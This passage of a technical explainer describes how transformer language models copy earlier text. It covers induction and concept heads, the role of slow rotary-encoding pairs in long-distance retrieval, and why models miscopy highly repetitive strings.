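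### What this means for matching by tokens

These cases are strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a head finds the longest exact match and copies what followed. They are weaker evidence against token matching in general, because every candidate in the test was an earlier occurrence of the current token, so at least one token always matched. Oskin's count also seems to cover only unbroken matches, since it leaves out the "to" two places before "the" in both "to pay the" and "to tell the". Soft context matching would give that gapped match some weight.

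Gapped matches probably do not explain the whole advantage. The learned similarity over eight tokens could have used them, yet it did no better than the suffix rule. A better explanation is that vectors in the middle layers encode more than nearby words. By layer 15, the vector at "the" may carry information about the scene or the people in it, and queries and keys can also match on that information. Saanum and colleagues' example of the two cousins called David also suggests this. The two accounts are compatible if an identical token narrows down the candidates and the wider context determines the choice between them.

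The low suffix overlap is less surprising given how Oskin selected the cases. When the suffix rule fails, a better choice will often have a shorter matching suffix. Oskin also did not measure how often the other candidates shared no preceding token. The reader heads do favour longer matches when these exist.

The more serious gap is that Oskin never disabled the reader heads. By layer 15 the model may already predict the next word well, and the heads might attend to places where that word occurs without contributing much to the prediction. Wu and colleagues' experiments make a causal role plausible, but they tested other versions of Mistral, and nobody has shown that removing these 16 reader heads causes the failures. The census also covered extracts of only 2,048 tokens. When a model retrieved a planted item from 128,000 tokens away, attention to distant text peaked at layer 15, which places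 long-range retrieval in the same part of the network but not necessarily in the same heads.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A model can also carry over the meaning of a passage without its exact wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished token heads, which copy the next token, from concept heads, which carry the meaning of a whole word or name that may span several tokens.

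To find both groups, the researchers gave a model a series of random tokens followed by a name, and then repeated the random tokens. They also prepared a corrupted prompt, in which other tokens replaced the first copy. They recorded one head's output at the last repeated token in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, which was two steps away, the head had probably carried the whole name. In a similar test, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured whether a head promoted the very next token.

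The two rankings had little in common. In Llama-2-7B, token heads attended to the next token to copy, as induction heads do. Concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather a word's meaning. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", which spans three tokens, the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by fixing its heads' outputs at their average values. The model had to read a list of ten words and write a second list that copied, translated or otherwise transformed the first.

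| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model could still copy English words after losing either the token heads or the concept heads, because either set can reproduce them. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers also inserted the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then produced the first prompt's word in Chinese, so these heads seem to carry meaning that does not depend on language.

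Llama-2-7B paraphrased when it had to copy a whole sentence with its top 32 token heads disabled. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and rearranged the ending. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop, wrote a single expression that built the same list. A model in this condition might quote the pump clause as "the supplier shall compensate the buyer", which conveys the meaning but would not work as a quotation in a contract.

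These are individual examples, not measured rates, and when Feucht and colleagues disabled more heads, the copying stopped altogether. In Wu and colleagues' examples, disabling 100 retrieval heads also ruined paraphrases, turning the invented name "Virelia's Crescent Lake" into "Vire's Crest". The larger number of heads may explain this. An invented name also has no familiar meaning that a concept head could carry, so the model probably has to copy it token by token.

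### Removing induction heads from ordered recall

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether induction heads are needed to reproduce a list in the right order. They showed models ten lists, each of 14 different letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to write the copy of the tenth. Since the lists drew on only 25 letters, a typical letter appeared in five or six of them, usually followed by a different letter each time. Matching one letter was therefore not enough to continue the right list.

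They measured how often the model, after recalling one letter, went on to the letter that came next in the list.

| Model | No heads disabled | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
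| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The difference between disabling induction heads and disabling random heads is clearest at 50 heads, especially in the two instruction-tuned models. At 100 heads, three of the four models also fail the task when the disabled heads are random. Results varied widely between prompts. With 25 heads disabled, the base Llama model did slightly better when they were induction heads (0.54) than when they were random (0.46).

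The ranking may also not have isolated induction heads well. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.31 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with little variation between them. Ma and colleagues measured only 0.023 for the heads outside their top 16 in the same model. A gap this large suggests that the two groups calculated the score differently.

A single matching token had much less influence than the letter lists might suggest. When Bajaj and colleagues showed the base models 500 random words and then repeated one from the middle, the models gave the word that had originally followed it a probability between 0.06 and 7.1 percent. The models give the next word in a sequence a high probability only when there is more evidence that the sequence is recurring.

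*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested a cue of two tokens. Each prompt contained five short sequences, such as "B A H" and "C A F", that shared a middle token and had 200 random tokens between them. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one sequence, and the four transformers usually gave the correct third token a higher probability than the other four endings. Without their induction heads, they often spread the probability over several endings. This suggests that induction heads help combine the two tokens of the cue.

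The same paper used prompts in which one token recurred many times with different successors. In 13 of 16 comparisons, removing induction heads lowered the probability of those successors more than removing random heads did, but the median difference was only 0.0000352. The direction is fairly consistent, but this test cannot show how much the heads matter when a model copies a real passage.

Copying depends on more than a few heads. In one model that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined, the five clearest induction heads accounted for 60.8 percent of the model's ability to copy random tokens. Removing a larger group of heads, identified from the weights alone, eliminated almost all of that ability. Most heads in the group had little effect when removed individually, so a study that disables heads one at a time would miss them.

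Induction heads also matter more as the model reads more text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared them with function-vector heads, which help a model identify the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Early in the text, except in the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads. That harm then levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually exceeded it.

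## How a match works across a long distance

When the letter starts to quote the pump clause, some attention head has to give a high score to a key about 20,000 tokens back. Over that distance, rotary encoding has turned most of the key's dimensions by more than a full circle relative to the query, so they may lower the score as easily as raise it. The key still gets a high score because the dimensions that rotate most slowly have barely turned.

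Oskin ran most of the direct tests, mainly on Mistral-7B and sometimes on Llama-3.1-8B, often with only 8 or 16 documents per test. Other researchers have confirmed the role of the slow dimensions in several more models, but not the results on timing and stored values.

### Fast and slow pairs

For a query and a key that are $m$ tokens apart, the score is a sum with one term for each of the 64 pairs of dimensions in a Mistral-7B head:

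$$S(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{63}a_n\cos(m\,\omega_n+\varphi_n),\qquad \omega_n=B^{-n/64}$$

Here $a_n$ is, up to a constant factor, the product of the lengths of the query's and key's parts in pair $n$, and $\varphi_n$ is the angle between those parts before rotation. The base $B$ determines how widely the rates are spread. Mistral-7B's base of one million gives rates from one turn every six tokens to one turn every five million.

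If the query and key point the same way in a pair, that pair adds its full $a_n$ at distance zero. After a turn of one radian (57 degrees) it adds 54 percent of that, after a quarter turn it adds nothing, and after half a turn it subtracts the full amount. A suitable $\varphi_n$ can compensate for the turn if the distance is fixed, as it is in previous-token heads. Barbero and colleagues proved that RoPE lets a head attend to the previous token as sharply as required, which a head without position encoding cannot do. They also found that previous-token heads in Gemma 7B rely mostly on the fastest pairs. But the distance to a repeated passage is not fixed in advance, so the fast pairs cannot consistently help a head find one.

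Oskin counts a pair as still in agreement if it has turned by less than about one radian between the two tokens. By this rule, 39 of the 64 pairs agree at 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000, 18 at 20,000 and 15 at 32,768, the longest distance Mistral-7B was trained on. These numbers follow from the rotation rates alone:

$$\text{pairs in agreement}\approx 64\left(1-\frac{\ln m}{\ln B}\right)$$

Each tenfold increase in distance therefore reduces the number of pairs that agree by about 11. With the original RoPE base of 10,000, no pair would agree at 20,000 tokens, which helps explain why long-context models use larger bases. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length from the related fact that a head's tendency to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones weakens with distance. It also warns that a model whose base is too small may still predict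 ordinary text well even when it can no longer retrieve distant information.

### Evidence that the slow pairs carry the match

In one document of 8,000 tokens, the 15 slowest pairs supplied 59 percent of the score between queries and distant keys, compared with the 23 percent they would supply if all 64 pairs contributed equally. Oskin then removed the other 49 pairs from every key more than 1,024 tokens old. Average surprisal rose by only 0.032 nats, and the model found the planted item in all 38 trials.

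Keeping the 15 fastest pairs instead raised surprisal by 6.85 nats, and the model found none of the 30 items. This comparison exaggerates how much better slow pairs carry content than fast ones, because the change also disabled the attention sink, whose share of attention fell from 46 percent to 0.05 percent.

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, ran a more selective test. They gave three models 20 documents and a question that only one document answered. They masked some of the 128 dimensions only in heads where the question and answer attended strongly to the documents. The table gives accuracy averaged over three positions for the document containing the answer.

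| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

In two of the models, masking the slowest 16 dimensions reduced accuracy more when the answer was far from the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 13.8 percent when the answer was in the first document, but did not fall when it was in the last, just before the question. OLMo showed the same pattern more weakly. Qwen's accuracy dropped to about 20 percent wherever the answer was, so its slow dimensions also seem to matter for nearby text.

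*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* repeats this test with better controls. Zeroing the slowest 32 dimensions in 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads reduced its recall of a planted passphrase from 100 to 18 percent, whereas zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98 percent. In a milder test with 16 dimensions, recall fell to 88.5 percent for retrieval heads and stayed at 100 percent for other heads from the same layers. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested, although most prompts were only 4,096 tokens long. The effect can be missed if too few heads are changed. In Mistral-7B, changing 31 percent of the retrieval heads had almost no effect, but changing all of them lowered recall by 69 percentage points.

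One practical use of these results is a method described in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026). It selects distant tokens by comparing only the slow dimensions of retrieval heads, which takes less computation than calculating the full scores.

### Moving distant keys

If a distant match depends on pairs that barely turn, the exact position of the key should hardly matter. Oskin tested this by changing the positions of stored keys just before Mistral-7B answered a question about a planted seven-digit code. Each of 25 changes left the code readable in all 300 trials. One of these changes moved every distant key, including those of all seven digits, to the same position.

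In another test, all the distant tokens in a 32,000-token text shared one position, just beyond the recent tokens. Average surprisal was 2.1863 nats, compared with 2.1857 under ordinary attention, and the model found 14 of 16 planted items either way. But retrieval failed when the distant keys were at the current token's position.

Mistral-7B failed gradually at positions beyond its trained range. It read the full code in 99.3 percent of trials when its keys were 40,000 tokens back, 96.0 percent at 60,000 and 21.3 percent at 100,000. By the one-radian rule, 14 pairs agree at 40,000 tokens and 10 at 100,000. The loss of pairs may not be the only cause of the failure, because the model was also never trained on the angles that the slow pairs reach at these distances.

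Long texts can also disrupt the attention sink. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama-3-8B and two other models, the queries and keys within a head form tight clusters that point in roughly opposite directions. The typical score is therefore negative. The sink's key is unusually short, so its score is close to zero and it receives the most attention by default. A relevant key must outscore the sink to receive much attention. Beyond the training length, rotation spreads the two clusters until they overlap. Irrelevant keys can then outscore the sink, and the head mixes unwanted tokens into its output.

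Oskin's measurements fit this account. The models read up to a million tokens while attending only to recent text and the sink. Average surprisal rose by 0.58 nats in Mistral-7B and 1.15 in Llama-3.1-8B when the sink was at its true distance, but stayed flat when the sink was moved inside the trained range. Shifting the entire text by a million positions also changed almost nothing, because the distances between tokens stayed the same.

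Oskin also combined displacement with removing fast pairs. Each 32,000-token document contained the code and two decoys of the same form, and the keys of the passage with the code were inside the trained range. Mistral-7B gave the right code in all 16 documents when each distant key kept 22 slow pairs, and in 14 of them when each kept 15. Two errors could easily be due to chance, so the exact number of pairs required is uncertain. Average surprisal changed by less than 0.001 nats throughout, so a loss of recall would not have been visible in it.

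### Limits of the slow pairs

Even a slow pair turns too far if the text is long enough. Barbero and colleagues proved, for a single pair, that a head cannot keep nearly all of its attention on a chosen token in a sufficiently long text. They suggested leaving the slowest pairs unrotated. In two-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch, leaving the slowest quarter unrotated slightly improved predictions on contexts of 8,000 tokens.

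*CoPE* (2026) also argues that the slow pairs carry content unreliably, because they get worse at distinguishing tokens as distance grows. It attributes failures beyond the training length to these pairs, which do not complete a full turn during training. A method that softly clips them did better than standard RoPE at the lengths the paper reports. This criticism is compatible with the masking experiments, since the slow pairs may be a trained model's best channel for distant matches and still be a poor one.

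*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the context grows, attention with RoPE loses its preference for nearer positions. It also stops ranking keys consistently by content, so a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different one. The analysis depends only on the length of the context, whereas trained heads can reduce the problem by relying more on slow pairs. This may reconcile the result with the displacement tests, in which the code remained readable at every position tried inside the trained range except the current token's own.

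*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) lets each pair have a different weight, as pairs do in real models. Over a long range of distances, the contribution of the fast pairs averages close to zero and varies like random noise. If the fast pairs contribute much of the score, this noise can reverse how two keys rank by score. If they contribute too little, moving a key by one token hardly changes its score, so the head cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, a head can't avoid both problems beyond a certain length.

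The researchers estimated the two risks from the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 49 test settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more exposed to reversals, while retrieval tasks with several keys were relatively more exposed to the loss of position. Adjusting the fast pairs in selected heads improved accuracy in nearly two thirds of the settings, by up to 25 percentage points. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several adjustments on the same examples and reported the best result. Still, the study suggests that fast pairs can matter in distant retrieval when similar items compete, which is not apparent from Oskin's 16 documents.

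According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, models learn to use rotation rates that suit the distances between related tokens in their training data. A model trained on other kinds of data might therefore use different pairs for the same purpose.

### How a passage keeps its internal order

Mistral-7B copied the seven digits of a code in order even when they all shared one position, where rotation cannot indicate which comes first. It had probably recorded the order when it first read the passage. The digits were next to each other then, so previous-token heads could use the fast pairs to record each digit's predecessor, as in the induction circuit. Once the model has written a "4", a query can find the key of the "7" that followed it in the passage, whatever position that key now has.

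Copying a code that contains the same digit twice requires keys that hold information about more of the preceding tokens, and they seem to. Oskin measured how strongly nearby tokens contributed to a distant key. The token at the key's own position contributed a vector of length 4.9, the one before it 2.6, and the one four places back 1.3. A later query can therefore match on several preceding tokens, as in soft context matching.

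The weights of Mistral-7B also fit this explanation. Oskin identified 248 heads that read such information from keys, and 167 of them received their strongest input from a head in the first two layers. Those early heads put 49 percent of their attention on the previous token, compared with 1.8 percent for heads in general. In another test, the fastest 21 or 27 pairs of each distant key encoded the token's place within its own passage instead of its position in the document. The model still found every code, with or without decoys.

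Copying a code correctly depends on the differences between the stored keys. When artificial keys made all digits of a code identical, between 70 and 99 percent of the attention on distant text still reached the right passage, but the model failed to reproduce the code in all 16 trials. The model also retains some information about order across longer stretches. With every distant token at one position, it correctly answered 30 of 40 questions about the order of two distant mentions, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

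This explanation is inferred from the weights and from what happens when positions change later. Oskin did not test it more directly by disabling the early previous-token heads while the model reads the passage, then checking whether the model later copies the tokens in the wrong order.

### When the passage must be visible

Stored keys and values never change, so if a passage is hidden when the model processes an important word of the question, the passage cannot affect what the model stores for that word.

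Oskin blocked Mistral-7B's access to the passage containing the code until a chosen point in the question or answer. The question shared a distinctive word, the anchor word, with the passage. Some documents also contained three decoys of the same form.

| When the passage was visible | No decoys | Three decoys |
|---|---|---|
| From the anchor word onwards | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| From four tokens before the first digit, after the anchor word | 15 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
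| From one token before the first digit | 14 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
| Only from the prediction of the first digit | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 |
| At first, but hidden again before the digits | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 |

Two successes in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 59 percent, while eight successes in eight trials make a rate below about 68 percent unlikely. The difference between these two conditions is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

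The boundary was sharper in a larger set of tests. With three decoys, Mistral-7B gave the right code in 75 of 81 trials when the passage became visible one position before the anchor word, and in none when it became visible one position after. The same change took Llama-3.1-8B, at 128,000 tokens, from 7 correct trials out of 8 to none.

This is probably because heads use the anchor word to link the question to one passage, then store information about that link at the word's position. Later tokens can use this information to choose between passages of the same form. Without it, the query that predicts the first digit has little to distinguish the right code from the decoys. The information does not include the code itself, so the passage must stay visible until the model has copied the last digit.

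Competition from decoys does not explain every failure. In the larger set of tests, Mistral-7B also failed in all 28 trials without decoys when the passage became visible just after the anchor word, although it usually succeeded in the smaller set. The tests in the larger set were longer and included a worked example of a question and answer, which may explain the difference. The example contains another code in the expected format, and the model might copy that format or follow the example's connection before it uses the newly visible passage.

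### Late arrivals and re-encoding

The worked example also appears to cause failures when the passage arrives during the answer. Oskin made the passage visible only after the model had written the anchor word itself. The two models succeeded in 47 of 48 trials when the request simply asked them to copy the code. They failed in all 64 trials when the request included one worked example of the same format.

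Re-encoding fixed most of these failures. The software discarded the stored keys and values for the request and for everything the model had written since, then processed the same tokens again with the passage visible. The models gave the right code in 57 of 64 trials, and in 58 of 64 when Oskin repeated the test. Mistral-7B produced all seven failures in the first run.

The repair works because the model computes new keys and values for the anchor word and the rest of the request, this time with access to the passage, which itself stays unchanged. In a related test, a late passage received only 5 to 8 percent of the attention it would have received if visible from the start. Re-encoding raised the number of correct answers from 1 of 81 to all 81. Based on these results, Oskin built a retrieval system that fetches passages before it encodes the question, and re-encodes the question if it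 fetches more while answering.

### Why the stored values must be the model's own

To test the values separately from the keys, Oskin left the keys of an 8,000-token document unchanged and replaced the values of its distant tokens.

| Replacement for distant values | Increase in average surprisal |
|---|---|
| A code for the token's identity alone | 0.44 nats |
| Zeros | 0.82 nats |
| Codes for the wrong tokens | 2.8 to 3.1 nats |

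A wrong value does more harm than a value of zero because the keys still direct attention to it, so the model receives false information instead of none. The identity code did better than zeros because much of the information in a value is which token it belongs to. It was still a poor substitute, since a value also contains information about the token's context, in a form that later parts of the network have learned to use.

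Copying is even easier to disrupt. With artificial values for the planted code, attention still reached the right passage, but the model did not recall the code exactly in any of the 16 trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, artificial values raised average surprisal by only 0.017 nats, so a change that barely affects average surprisal can still prevent exact recall.

The model can still find the code when the passage's keys and values are computed without the preceding text. Oskin had the model process the passage on its own and used the resulting keys and values in place of the originals. The model found the code in all 16 trials at 32,000 tokens, all 16 at 128,000 and all 14 at one million. Yet these keys were less similar to the originals (cosine similarity 0.84) than a set of artificial keys that had failed completely (0.94). Keys and values that the model computes together apparently stay consistent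 with each other in ways that a close approximation does not. Oskin has not tested whether the model can read a passage encoded on its own equally well when similar passages compete with it.

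## Copying errors when the text repeats itself

An induction head locates its position in a passage by matching the last few tokens, so it can pick the wrong position when those tokens occur more than once. Suppose a model is copying "a b a b a b a c", with one token per letter, using a head that matches exactly three tokens. After "a b a b a b a", the next letter should be "c". But "a b a" occurs three times in the source, followed twice by "b" and once by "c", and it occurs two more times earlier in the copy, followed by "b" both times. Four of the five matches therefore lead to the wrong letter. The head would need to match at least six letters to find the right position, and each additional "a b" in the source would raise that minimum by two.

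Knowing when to stop can be even harder. Suppose the source is 300 copies of the letter "b", followed by an end marker. Any match gives the right letter until the model has written all 300. At that point, a three-letter match finds 594 places where another "b" follows, half in the source and half in the copy, and only one where the end marker follows. A longer match hardly helps unless it covers all 300 letters.

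A model could avoid both problems by copying by position, reading the 40th token of the source to write the 40th token of the copy. This works for any string, but the model has to work out how far back to look. If the source has $n$ tokens and three separator tokens come between it and the copy, the right token is always $n+2$ places before the latest one. A head that looks back a fixed distance can therefore copy strings of only one length.

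### Tests on frontier models

In June 2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on copying strings made from only two symbols. Each symbol was a single token for every model, so unusual tokenization cannot explain the errors.

Some strings were 95 percent "a" and 5 percent "b", in random order. The others came from repeatedly joining two copies of the string so far with a random digit between them. For example, 0 might become 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. In these strings, stretches of many lengths repeat with different digits after them. The researchers tested 50 strings of each kind in each of five length ranges, from 128 to 4,095 symbols.

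In a more practical task, the models had to rewrite a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as a pendulum or a pulse train, and repeated exactly every two to ten values. A match that covers one full cycle always gives the right next number, so the main difficulty is probably stopping after the right number of cycles.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. They became less accurate as the strings got longer, and often failed on well over half of the longer ones. Some of this decline would occur even if the error rate per token stayed the same, because a single wrong token makes the whole copy wrong. A model that copies each token correctly 99.9 percent of the time would reproduce 37 percent of 1,000-token strings and 2 percent of 4,000-token strings.

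To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, the researchers fixed the length of each string at 1,000 symbols. They built each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a small probability. With blocks of ten, a flip rate of 2 percent leaves 82 percent of the blocks intact, and a rate of 10 percent leaves 35 percent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact, at every block length. Random flips help a model that copies by matching, because each flip makes its surroundings easier to recognise, but they should make no difference to a model that copies purely by position.

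*Copying Under Repetition* reports a similar contrast for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter, in 43 of 250 with runs of about 100 letters, and in none with random letters. Asked to copy 300 b's, it once wrote 79,984 characters. If each token held four b's, it stopped only because it reached its limit of 20,000 output tokens.

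Tokenization may make long runs of one letter easier or harder to copy. OpenAI's tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 tokens of four letters each, and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens plus one of two letters. The model then has to count tokens instead of letters, and the last token can show where the run ends.

In the June tests, DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning off and Gemini ran with it set to low, so the results mostly reflect direct copying. Models released since then may do better.

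### Why copying by position takes two layers

The same paper states a theorem that one attention layer cannot copy every binary string of up to five digits if its attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. This covers RoPE, models with no position encoding (NoPE) and ALiBi, which lowers scores in proportion to distance. The published proof has a gap, because two of the prompts it compares also differ in a digit that the model has already copied. But a similar argument works for strings of up to six digits.

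In such a layer, every visible token pushes the prediction towards 0 or 1 by an amount that depends only on that token, its distance and the current token. Suppose the current token is 0, and let $c_r$ be how much more a token $r$ places back favours predicting 0 if it is a 0 than if it is a 1. Each row below compares two prompts of equal length, with three separator tokens between source and copy.

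| Next digit is 0 | Next digit is 1 | Required condition |
|---|---|---|
| Source 000, copied 00 | Source 101, copied 10 | $c_1+c_5+c_7>0$ |
| Source 1001, copied 10 | Source 0010, copied 00 | $c_6-c_1-c_5-c_8>0$ |
| Source 001100, copied 0 | Source 010000, copied 0 | $c_8-c_6-c_7>0$ |

In the first row, for example, the prompts differ in the first copied digit (one place back), the third source digit (five places back) and the first source digit (seven places back). The left-hand prompt has a 0 in all three places and must favour 0 more strongly than the right-hand prompt, so the three terms must add up to more than zero. Adding all three conditions gives $0>0$, so no single layer can meet them all. As in the original theorem, this applies to one head without a feed-forward part.

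A second theorem shows that two layers with RoPE are enough. In the first layer, each digit divides its attention between two marker tokens just before its own string. RoPE's rotation makes this division depend on the digit's distance from the markers, so the digit's vector encodes its position in the string. The second layer then matches each position in the copy to the same position in the source. This construction can copy every binary string of up to $\rho^2/(1000\ln\rho)$ digits, where $\rho$ is the overall size of the model's weights. For $\rho = 10{,}000$, the limit is about 10,900 digits.

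Suitable weights therefore exist, but training does not reliably find them. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of up to 100 random binary digits. The models copied random strings perfectly but did poorly when one digit was much more common than the other, as one would expect if they matched context. Training on such unbalanced strings made them almost perfect on every type of string within the training lengths. But this accuracy did not extend to longer strings with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE or a mixture of RoPE and NoPE.

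Attention maps of a two-layer RoPE model suggest that it learned a mix of both methods. In the first layer, some attention went to the separator tokens around the source, which copying by position would require. Some went to tokens a fixed distance back, which the researchers interpret as a sign of context matching. In the second layer, attention went to the correct digit and also to wrong digits nearby, at regular intervals. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the separators became fragmented.

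This mixture would explain why the frontier models did worse both on longer strings and on more repetitive ones. But the maps come from a tiny model trained only to copy, so they are not direct evidence about the large models.

### Numbering rows and columns

2D-RoPE, a proposed encoding, makes copying by position easier to learn. It gives each token two positions: a row, which increases at every line break, and a column, which resets to zero at every line break. Half of the dimensions in each query and key rotate with the row and the other half with the column. Suppose one line contains "Input:" and a string of digits, and the next contains "Output:" and the copy. After writing the third digit, the model needs the fourth digit of the input, which is one row up and one column to the right. This offset is the same whatever the length of the string.

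A single layer with 2D-RoPE can represent this rule. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 digits perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length, and 12-layer models perfectly copied strings up to 100 times that length.

The researchers also trained language models on ordinary web text, then fine-tuned them to copy unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of strings copied exactly. The hybrid alternates RoPE and 2D-RoPE layers.

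| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 million parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million, hybrid | 99.2 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion, hybrid | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

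2D-RoPE did not noticeably harm other abilities. The larger 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8 percent on common-sense tests, compared with 45.9 percent for RoPE, and the 730-million-parameter versions predicted ordinary text about equally well.

The results for strings built by the joining rule are less reliable. For the larger 2D-RoPE model at 8,000 tokens, the paper gives 87.3 percent in one table and 1.8 percent in another, apparently for the same training settings. The second table lists 87.3 percent for a model a quarter of the size.

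The paper's 2D-RoPE models also copy much better than the five frontier models, but the researchers fine-tuned the 2D-RoPE models on copying tasks and did not fine-tune the frontier models. Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison because they fine-tuned it on the same unbalanced strings, and it still failed to copy reliably.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks that match the structure of the text, so it suits a list or table that the model copies line by line. It would probably help less with the pump clause, which might begin halfway through a line in the contract and at a different column in the letter. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns from each token's vector when to start a new row. When an asterisk replaced the line break, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage, but Auto-2D-RoPE still copied strings beyond the training length.

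### How rounding can lose count

Even a model that counts tokens may miscount a long run of identical ones. *Copying Under Repetition* proves this for transformers whose only positional information is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. This class includes NoPE and some versions of ALiBi, but not RoPE.

The proof depends on how computers round when they add numbers. To compute attention weights, the software adds up one term per visible token. In a long run of identical tokens, many of these terms are equal. If the software adds them one at a time and rounds after each addition, the sum eventually stops growing. For example, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

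Once this has happened in every layer, adding another copy of the letter does not change the model's prediction. If the model correctly wrote the last letter of the run, it must then keep writing that letter instead of the end marker, even if its layers are made wider.

Actual software may not reach this limit. Many attention programs add these terms as 32-bit numbers, so the same count would stall only at about 16.8 million. They may also add the terms in a different order than the proof does. Rounding therefore probably does not explain why Qwen3.5 fails at 300 letters, although the runaway copying looks the same.

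### Storing positions as remainders

The researchers also designed a two-layer transformer that can copy any string up to a chosen length and then stop, even with very low numerical precision. It records how far each source token is from a marker at the start of the source, and how far each copied token is from a marker at the start of the copy.

RoPE rotates queries and keys, which changes how much attention each token receives but not the information a head gets from it. In a run of identical letters, all the values are the same, so moving attention from one letter to another doesn't change the head's output. The new design rotates the values instead, so the information a head gets from the marker depends on how far away it is.

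Each head in the first layer has its own period. A head with period 5 completes a full turn every five tokens, so it records the distance divided by 5 as a remainder from 0 to 4. With heads of periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 1,234 becomes:

$$1234\rightarrow(4,\,2,\,2,\,12)$$

No two distances below $5\times7\times11\times13=5{,}005$ have the same four remainders, by the Chinese remainder theorem. Positions on a single clock with 5,005 positions would be 0.07 degrees apart, while the closest positions on any of these four clocks are about 28 degrees apart, so the code tolerates coarse rounding.

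After writing 1,234 letters, the model must find the source token at position 1,235. The second layer moves each remainder forward by one, which gives (0, 3, 3, 0), and attends to the source token with those remainders, without comparing any letters. If the source is longer than 1,234 letters, this token is the next letter. Otherwise, it is the end marker, and the model stops.

To test whether models can learn this method, the researchers trained small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, with varying amounts of repetition. The models with rotated values had two layers, the first with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13. The standard models had six wider layers. The table gives the share of strings near the maximum training length that each model copied exactly, averaged over three training runs.

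| Position encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Rotated values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These scores somewhat overstate how well the models copy, because the models always received the correct preceding letters, so one error could not lead to others. The RoPE result for a single repeated letter also varied widely between training runs.

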